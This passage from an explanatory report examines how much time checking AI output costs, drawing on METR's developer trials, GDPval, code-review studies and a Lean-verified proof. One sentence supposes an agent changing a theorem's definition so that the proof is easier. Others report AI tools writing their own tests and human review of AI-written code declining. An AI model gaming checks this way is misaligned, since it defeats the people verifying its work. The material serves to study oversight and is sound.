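| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With only 12 participants, the confidence intervals for accuracy and for both times are consistent with no difference. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes that possibility. The rise is still a reason for caution, because someone who feels sure of a wrong answer is unlikely to check it again.

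The display may have encouraged this confidence by putting a green tick next to each requirement the agent had supposedly met. The researchers wrote these entries by hand from the agent's own record, so if the record was wrong, the tick was wrong too. A summary written by another AI model could add more mistakes.

The list of assumptions seems the most useful part, because it directs people to things they know and the agent does not. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price at the aquarium, and only two participants in the first study noticed this assumption. A parent who saw "assumes you are not a Washington resident" could correct it immediately, without reading the rest of the record.

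### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, people can sometimes trust a result without reading its proof. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without sleeping would take more than six months.

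Nobody had to, because the proof was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A small program at the centre of Lean, called the kernel, confirms that every step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms and the results already proved. The kernel rejects any step that does not follow, however complicated or error-prone the AI model that found it.

The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes computer checks that also confirmed a later, shorter version of 76,000 lines. This version is easier to study, but people did not need it to know that the theorem was true.

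The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is short: apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of exactly one half. People also have to check the definitions, because a proof that used a slightly wrong definition of the zeta function would be valid but about something else. This takes care because Lean's conventions can differ from those of ordinary mathematics. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero, so a formula can have a value where it would ordinarily have none.

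Reviewers also look at which axioms the proof uses, which Lean can list, because anyone can add an axiom to a Lean file, including the conclusion they want to prove. Finally, people have to trust the kernel. It is small enough for experts to examine closely, and they can run the same proof through a second checker that someone else wrote.

The human effort needed for verification therefore depends on the length of the statement and its definitions, and hardly at all on the length of the proof. No other aid in the table reduces the effect of length nearly as much. A sound kernel also limits cheating because it rejects false steps, but an agent could still change a definition to make the theorem easier, so people should settle the statement and the definitions before the agent starts.

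### Work without an exact specification

This method works because mathematicians can state exactly what they want before anyone has a proof. An employer can reasonably ask for a briefing that is "accurate, balanced and useful for Thursday's meeting", but can't define those qualities exactly enough for a program to check them.

Software is somewhere in between. Programmers can write tests that run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. But Wang and colleagues note that developers rarely write the tests before they ask an AI tool for code. The tool then writes both, so the tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct. The developer still has to check whether they capture what the program was supposed to do. A reusable test can save a lot of checking, but for work such as data analysis or interface design, it is hard to define what counts as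 a pass.

People also work out what they want as they go. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed the estimated price each wanted a different calculation, using either the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. A program could have checked any of these once the participant had chosen it. One of the three also asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, noticed that one of the six was missing, and decided that five was probably good enough.

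An exact standard can also be wrong. In Ahuja's study, one answer key put a client in the wrong regulatory category. The scoring program marked two models wrong for giving the correct answer and gave a third a perfect score because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result looked implausible.

The assistant can still separate the parts of her report that exact rules can check from those they cannot. Ordinary software can confirm that the totals add up, that 14 May is a Thursday and that each quoted passage appears in its source. She would have to judge for herself whether the sources are good, whether the report leaves out an important objection and whether it answers her employer's question.

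## Whether checking cancels the time AI saves

Citations, tests and other aids make checking shorter, but they rarely make it unnecessary. Some critics of AI tools argue that the remaining checks use up all the time the tools save. The argument has four premises:

1. An AI tool drafts the work faster than a person can.
2. Someone has to check the draft before anyone relies on it.
3. Checking and repairing the draft take about as long as the tool saved.
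4. The finished work is not enough better to make up for this.

In the invented example of the executive assistant, the tool saved 55 minutes of writing. Checking and repair used up about 20 of those minutes on the familiar subject and all of them on the unfamiliar one. Researchers have to measure checking and repair time in real work to find out which case is more typical.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

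The best-known evidence for the argument comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on open-source projects they already knew well. On average, the programmers had contributed to their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

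The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they could not pick easier ones for one condition. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

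The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Nobody had expected this:

| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
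| Measured change | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data. That figure describes a typical task, while total hours rose by 24%. A method that better allows for the small number of developers gives an interval of −0.2% to 41.6% for the 19% figure, which just includes no effect. Because no developer did the same task both with and without AI, the share of tasks on which AI helped is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

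Another trial could easily have a different result. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that if the effect of AI varied between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics, repeated trials could find anything from a 55% fall in task time to a 193% rise. A slowdown would still be more likely than not.

### How much of the slowdown was checking

METR's record of how the developers spent their time suggests that checking explains only part of the slowdown, though commentators often blame it for the whole. The researchers labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. In 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output, and about 4% waiting for it.

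Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output takes 9% of the longer time, or about 11 minutes. Without that work, the task would still take about 108 minutes, and without the waiting as well, it would take between 103 and 104. Reviewing and cleaning up therefore seem to account for a little more than half of the slowdown, though these estimates are rough because the recordings cover only some of the tasks.

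The developers did save time on some tasks. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. They spent a larger share writing prompts, and a slightly larger share doing nothing visible on the screen.

The 9% probably understates the time spent on verification. Testing and debugging had a separate label, which would have included some of the time spent tracking down faults in AI code. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and just over half said they often had to make major changes to it.

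Some of the lost time came from failed attempts. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid everything and wrote the code by hand. Most of an hour like that is lost because the tool can't do the job, and easier checking would save only the time the developer spent finding that out.

A developer who finishes a task submits a pull request, a proposed code change that another contributor reviews before it becomes part of the project. After submitting it, the developers spent an average of 15 minutes on fixes when they were allowed to use AI and 9 minutes when they were not, a difference that could be due to chance. METR counted this time but not the time the reviewer spent.

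Becker and colleagues found evidence for several other causes. The AI lacked information about the projects' unwritten rules, such as which odd line of code had to stay so that older data would still work. Developers also lost more time on kinds of tasks they had done before. Someone who already knows what to write gains less from a draft, however easy it is to check.

### Why self-reports are weak evidence

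After finishing their tasks, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their time by almost 40 percentage points. Some found working with AI less tiring, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time. More than two-thirds kept using Cursor after the trial. A tool that takes longer but is less tiring could still be worth having, though the developers disagreed about whether AI reduced their effort.

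In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast. When asked about the value of their work, they gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build a dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but it may hardly matter to the project.

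METR has reason to think even the lower figures are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

Surveys of the hours people spend correcting AI output have the same weakness, and many come from companies with something to sell. They also usually have no comparison group. Suppose an employee reports spending four hours a week on corrections. That employee comes out six hours ahead if the tool saves ten hours of drafting, but an hour behind if it saves three. Without AI, the employee would also have spent some time correcting their own drafts. Correction time can even rise because people give more work to a tool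 that helps them. Such surveys can show that correcting AI output is a common complaint, but not that it cancels the gains.

### The second trial

METR began a new trial with newer AI tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues announced in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable for measuring AI's current effect.

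METR's (2026) trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first trial and by an estimated 4% for the 47 new developers. The intervals ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones, so both include the possibility of no effect.

METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the trial missed the developers and tasks that gain most from AI. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One described holding back tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

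To see how this hides a speedup, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on the first seven and by 70% on the other three. It saves 24.5% of the developer's time across all ten tasks, but if the developer submits only the first seven, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

Although the developers in the first trial were very wrong about AI's overall effect, they were fairly good at predicting which tasks it would help with most, which makes their reasons for holding tasks back somewhat more credible. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a similar pattern in the second trial, with a 12% speedup on tasks that developers expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. These figures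 cover only tasks that developers submitted, so the ones they held back may have had more to gain.

The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others let an agent work on one task while they did something else, and had trouble saying how long the first task had taken.

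The second trial therefore can't show how much time AI saves, but it makes the 19% slowdown a poor description of later tools. Becker and colleagues believe developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

METR has since tried other methods. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 records of seven staff members working with Claude Code, a coding agent, in January 2026. It estimated that tasks would have taken between about 1.5 and 13 times as long without AI. However, the times without AI were another AI model's estimates, and the staff might never have attempted some of the tasks by hand.

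METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI, so the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

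### Where the gains survived

Earlier trials in other kinds of work found clear gains. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, an AI assistant helped agents solve about 14% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled agents gained about 30%, while the most skilled gained little or nothing and did slightly worse work.

Lijo summarises several other trials, all with older tools:

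| Work | Change in time with AI | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programming a simple web server | −56% | No clear difference |
| Office writing | −40% | Grades 18% higher |
| Consulting tasks that suited the AI | −25% | Scores 30% to 34% higher |
| A consulting task that did not suit the AI | −18% to −30% | 14 to 25 percentage points more wrong answers |
| Medical diagnosis | About two minutes longer per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |

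The times in the table include whatever checking people chose to do before they handed in their work. AI still saved time with that amount of checking, which may have been too little. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks it against the sources, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. If a trial measured only time, the second analyst would have the larger saving despite leaving both errors in.

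Something similar happened on the consulting task that the researchers had chosen because it looked like ordinary consulting work but GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took an average of 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. They saved an average of 11.5 minutes but were 24.5 percentage points more likely to be wrong. By Lijo's calculation, AI was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer would later take less than about 47 minutes to fix. For most business advice, it would take far longer.

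Lijo also ran an experiment on this trade-off, with an AI model instead of a person as the reviewer. The model checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures, and 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told it the true error rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that only 3% of briefs were faulty, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief and left an error in 22.5% of the briefs. By the times set in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to uncaught errors. People may behave differently, but the result shows how misplaced trust can look like higher productivity if nobody audits the finished work.

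### Counting the time for review

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the time saved by AI remains after review. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on real work from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and finance. Across 220 tasks, experienced professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do each task, and experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a model's work. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model when the paper came out, produced its version in about 4.5 minutes.

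If nobody reviews the output, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the professional. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the professional tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the whole task by hand if it was not good enough. They counted an output as good enough only if experts had rated it better than a professional's own work, which happened 39% of the time. The average time is then

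4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone. The professional could also keep trying the model until it succeeded. In the table, a number below 1 means working alone would have been faster.

| Model | Output rated better than the professional's | Speed without review | Speed with review, one try | Speed with review, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
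| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Review and rework took more time than GPT-4o saved, but less than GPT-5 saved. The calculation uses the same 109 minutes of review for every model, so the difference comes from how often the professional has to start again. At GPT-5's speed, trying the model once saves time if more than about 28% of its outputs are good enough.

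Nobody worked this way in a trial, and some of the assumptions are unfavorable to the models. A professional might accept an output slightly worse than their own. Other experts rated only about 29% of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's as bad or catastrophic. If the professional redid only those, the average time would fall to about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast as working alone. The calculation also leaves out the review that a professional's own work would often need.

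Other assumptions favour the models. The calculation assumes that the reviewer never misses a bad output, and it adds no extra penalty for catastrophic ones. The experts rated about 3% of the losing outputs catastrophic, which is nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced. If one of those reached a client, dealing with it could take more time than the model had saved on many other tasks.

Review time also limits the gain from better models. Using GDPval's numbers, Lijo points out that if an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing every output, even an instant and perfect model could make the work only 3.7 times as fast.

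But review time may fall as AI models improve. Lijo's model of a careful checker assumes that finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and dealing with a missed error takes 600. The best length for a check is then about 16 minutes when 20% of drafts are faulty and about 4 minutes when 2% are. Below about 0.85%, it is best not to check. The checker has to know the error rate to save this time, and people often misjudge it.

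### Whether ease of checking explains the pattern

The web server experiment had the largest time saving in the table, and its output was very easy to check because the programmers could run automatic tests and see at once whether their program passed. But METR's developers had to satisfy partly unwritten standards. A support agent who knows the customer's problem can quickly judge a suggested reply of a few sentences, while the consultants had an answer that looked plausible but was often wrong.

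But ease of checking can't explain most of the difference between the two programming studies. AI cut task time by 56% in the web server experiment and raised it by 19% in METR's study. Without any reviewing or cleaning up, METR's developers would still have been about 8% slower with AI. Better AI can't explain the difference either, because the web server experiment used a much older tool.

Prior knowledge may matter more. The least skilled support agents gained the most, while METR's developers, who were experts on their own projects, lost the most time on familiar kinds of task. Expertise makes people better at checking, so experts should gain more than beginners if checking is the main obstacle. Experts may gain less because they are already fast without help.

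The size of the task and the consequences of an error also differed. The web server was a small program written from scratch, while METR's developers had to fit each change into a large existing one. Their changes carried their names and went into software that other people use, so they had good reason to check carefully. A participant in a short experiment may face no consequences for a mistake.

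In a direct experiment, researchers would give similar workers the same task and the same AI, but give only half of them automatic tests or links to sources. They would time everyone and search the finished work for errors. If ease of checking matters as much as its advocates think, the workers with the tests or links should finish sooner without letting more errors through.

### Which premises hold

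AI tools draft much faster than people, but this speed helps only when the draft is usable. The developers METR studied in early 2025 rejected more than half of the suggestions they received.

Most drafts still need checking, even those from the best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. An office could stop checking one kind of work if errors became rare enough, but it would need a lot of evidence first. In Lijo's example, checks stop being worthwhile when the error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the rate was that low, the office would have to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors. When errors do little harm, skipping the check can make sense from the start.

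Checking and repair do not always take as long as the tool saved. They did for GPT-4o in the GDPval calculation, and they may still do so for someone who works on a subject they can barely check. METR's first trial only partly supports the claim that checking cancels the savings, because much of the slowdown had other causes, and the later estimates lean towards a saving. Some of the savings in other trials came from checking too little, but proper checking might not have used them all up. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that checking limits how much time AI can save. This limit matters more as drafting gets faster, because checking becomes a larger share of the work.

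The effect on quality depends on the task. AI saved time and improved quality in office writing and in the consulting work that suited it. On the consulting task that did not suit it, the extra errors probably outweighed the time saved, a worse outcome than the argument predicts. The doctors took longer with AI but reasoned better, so the extra time may have been worthwhile. A more accurate AI may also improve the finished work less than expected. In Lijo's model, a careful checker spends less time on better drafts, so about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 2%.

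Time that one person saves can also become work for someone else. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found that coding gains at 718 firms translated only partly into firm output, and that code review was the bottleneck with AI agents.

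## When output outgrows the capacity to review it

Code review becomes a bottleneck because the person who saves time by writing faster is usually not the person who approves the result. As an analogy, suppose four assistants each write five reports a week, and an editor spends two hours reading each report before it goes out. The 20 reports fill the editor's 40-hour week. With an AI tool, each assistant doubles their output to ten, so 40 reports arrive each week, but the editor still gets through only 20. After five weeks, 100 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait about five weeks. Unless someone else helps, the editor can stop the queue from growing only by reading faster or letting some reports go out unread.

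### How much gets checked

Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for how much checking gets done when people's time is limited:

checked share = min{1, m + (1 − m) × C/(κN)}

N is the number of items and κ is the human effort each one needs, so κN is the total effort needed. C is the effort reviewers have available, and m is the share of the checking that machines can do, however many items arrive. The "min" caps the result at 1 when reviewers have time to spare.

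Suppose machines can do a fifth of the checking, such as confirming that totals add up, and the editor has time for half the reports. Then m is 0.2, C/(κN) is 0.5, and the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of reports doubles again, C/(κN) falls to 0.25 and the checked share falls to 0.4.

| Share of checking that machines can do | Checked share, 40 reports a week | Checked share, 80 reports a week |
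|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 85% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

The result is better understood as a share of the checking work, although Gan calls it the share of outputs that can be checked. At 60%, the machine has done its fifth of the work on every report, but the editor has read only half of the reports. If the weekly total doubles from 40 to 80, the editor still reads 20, so the number that nobody reads triples from 20 to 60.

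The formula doesn't include which reports the editor chooses to read, though reading the 20 riskiest would catch more errors than reading 20 at random. Efficient reading and skimming also look the same in the formula. An editor who halves the time spent on each report appears to have halved κ, and the checked share rises even if the editor now misses half the errors.

C may also shrink in the long run. Gan assumes, much as Bainbridge did, that people learn to judge work by doing it. If firms hire fewer juniors because AI can do the drafting, they will later have fewer experienced reviewers. The decline would be slow. If 3.3% of senior reviewers leave each year and the intake of juniors halves, the number of seniors will still be 86% of the original ten years after the first smaller group becomes senior. Gan calls this prediction untested.

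### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month, and to do so within a year. The company set no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

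The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. AI's share of the increase is less certain. By comparing developers with others in the same month, He and colleagues estimated that adopting and using AI raised output about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, so their method could not attribute it to AI or anything else.

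The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

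Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People therefore reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

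Gan's formula implies that the share of pull requests with human review would have fallen to about 43% if reviewers had already been fully occupied and had kept spending the same time on each one. It fell only to 68%, so reviewers must have found more time or spent less on each pull request. The drop in comments suggests they spent less, even though the changes had become larger. But a reviewer can also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully and finding nothing wrong.

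### What flat reverts can show

Despite all this, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which cancel an earlier pull request, stayed flat or declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code base than a new feature.

Much of the human review may have been unnecessary. Even before the target, reviewers approved half of all pull requests without a comment. If those reviews rarely caught anything, the company lost little by dropping some of them. The automated reviewers may also have caught faults that people used to catch.

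The other interpretation is that the revert rate is too coarse a measure to show the harm. Engineers revert a change only if they notice a fault, trace it to that change and decide to undo it. Gan makes a similar point that the number of complaints and retractions depends on how often people detect problems and act on them, as well as how often problems occur. If faults became 50% more common and engineers noticed a third fewer of them, the revert rate would stay the same.

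Reverts also miss faults that engineers repair with a new change instead of undoing the old one. By April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. Reverts would also miss gradual harm, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

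The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden surge of changes that broke the product. If human reviewers had often been stopping serious failures, someone would probably have noticed when almost a third of changes began to go through without human review. It is much weaker evidence against subtle faults and harm that takes longer than the study to appear. The company could learn more by having experienced engineers carefully read a random sample of the changes no human had reviewed.

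### From code to releases

At the company He and colleagues studied, more code led to more merged changes, but across software in general, much of the increase seems to disappear before reaching users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and review code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

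The main measure was commits, which are sets of changes that a developer saves together. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30%.

The 180% and 30% figures are not quite comparable, because the first includes commits by agents that work alone. Those agents can't publish a release, so the second figure leaves them out. Comparing 140% with 30% is fairer, and the gap is still large.

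Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, a report for MIT Sloan, describes how the researchers attribute the gap to human work that AI has not speeded up, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. Their own figures help to show how much of it could come from review by colleagues:

| Increase with AI | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests opened | Releases |
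|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code completion | 228% | 36% | 11% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 20% |

Colleagues usually start reviewing once a developer opens a pull request. With code completion, nearly all of the shrinkage had happened by then, so their reviews can explain almost none of it. With agents, the share that happened after the pull request depends on where the measurement starts. In proportional terms, it was a little more than half of the shrinkage between commits and releases, but only about a sixth of the shrinkage between lines of code and releases.

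Even those shares are upper limits, because the later stages also include merging, testing and deciding what to publish. Some of the earlier shrinkage may come from developers checking and discarding AI code themselves. This is also verification, but it doesn't add to a colleague's review queue. Line counts can also rise because AI tools write longer code. A release can contain any number of changes, so a team that publishes once a month could double its work without publishing more often.

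Demirer and colleagues also estimate how well plentiful code can make up for scarce human effort at the next stage. If the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage increase in the next stage's output when its input rises by 1%, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily input can replace human effort. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the input raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

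This result depends on human effort staying fixed. According to Eastwood, Demirer recommends smaller teams and more resources for the later stages, such as merging, releasing and maintaining products. But faster review would not remove every limit. In four app marketplaces the researchers also studied, new apps had already passed any review. The number of new apps generally rose, but their total use in the first three months did not.

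### Who bears the cost

An author's own figures do not show the extra review time caused by something the author left out. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 software practitioners, 78% of whom reported more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. They use "reviewability debt" for the work a reviewer inherits when a change arrives without a clear reason, evidence of testing or a person who will answer for it. A reviewer might need an hour to work out the reason for an odd line of code that its author might have explained in a minute.

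Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. They asked some survey respondents how often various problems occurred compared with before AI-assisted writing.

| Problem | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|
| The pull request was too large | 60% | 13% |
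| The author could not explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The author's changes did not address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

The last two rows are improvements, so AI has not made every part of a reviewer's job harder. But 56% of reviewers found the work more draining than before, while 24% disagreed. One interviewee complained that authors in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Another described review as the main way of keeping up with what was happening in the product, a benefit that reverts do not measure. Only about 9% of the people invited to the survey gave usable responses, and people with more complaints may have been more likely to answer, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

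Many reviewers have responded by returning some of the work to the author. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 67% required an AI-written pull request to pass its tests before they would look at it, and 65% put off reviewing those with vague, generic descriptions. Passing tests was often not enough. If a change supposedly restructured the code without altering the program's behaviour, 52% would accept a person's work without further explanation, and 20% would accept an AI's. The true difference may be smaller, because the question about AI always came second and specifically mentioned additional human explanation.

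Such requirements can shorten the queue because authors who have to test and explain their work will probably submit less of it, and reviewers will need less time for each item. The total work may fall too, since the author often knows things the reviewer would have to reconstruct. The drawback is that reviewers may delay or reject good changes simply because AI wrote them.

### Whether an AI reviewer lightens the work

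An AI reviewer could reduce the human effort each change needs, but it could also attract more changes. In February 2025, GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on a pull request and leaves the decision to a person. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) studied the tool's effect on maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, by comparing 689 who began using it with others who had not.

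After adopting the tool, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Submissions from human accounts jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

Suppose an AI reviewer raises m in Gan's formula from 0.2 to 0.3, while people have time to check half of the items. The checked share rises from 60% to 65%. If the tool also attracts 10% more submissions, the share rises only to about 62%. That is still higher than before, but the maintainers have no less work to do.

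The evidence that the tool caused the extra work is not conclusive. Maintainers chose when to adopt it, and some may have done so because their projects were getting busier. Xu and colleagues also report that human changes reviewed by Copilot merged slightly faster than changes it had not reviewed, while automated changes it reviewed merged more slowly. But the comparison group mixed human and automated changes, and automated changes might have been slower even without Copilot's review. Most of the automated accounts followed fixed rules, and AI agents wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests.

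Newman and colleagues found a similar contrast between individual reviews and the total workload. Among reviewers who answered questions about using AI, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review had slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not. This suggests that adopting AI tools is not enough to clear the queue, even if their verdicts are reliable. It does not show that the tools caused the difficulty, because overloaded reviewers may be more likely to turn to AI.

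### People who run many agents

A person who directs many agents can submit far more work than colleagues can read. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined review rates in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had formally reviewed it.

In late 2025 and the first half of 2026, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. But this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally, which suggests that it came from the most prolific contributors and not from AI users in general.

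The researchers separately examined 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and called them fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about 50% in early 2024. Part of the drop came from changes in which projects were active. Among projects active throughout, the typical rate was 40%. The definition depends only on volume, so some accounts may have used older automation instead of AI agents.

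Three hundred pull requests a quarter is almost five per working day. If each one takes a colleague 20 minutes to review, one fleet operator takes up at least an hour and a half of other people's time every working day.

By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines of code had also fallen, to 36% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor almost tripled. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, spread over much more code. The estimate is rough because the two measures cover somewhat different sets of code, and longer AI-written code may need fewer comments per line. Still, it resembles what happened at the company He and colleagues studied, where the typical reviewer continued to comment on about three pull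 requests a month.

Bodkin and colleagues propose using some of this limited attention for comprehension audits. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they could not, the developer would have to pause any release that depended on that work. For a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, an auditor would need 17 random audits if a quarter of all work would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. No AI developer has tried this yet. The audits would also test whether people understand the work, not whether it is correct.

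### How far software speaks for other fields

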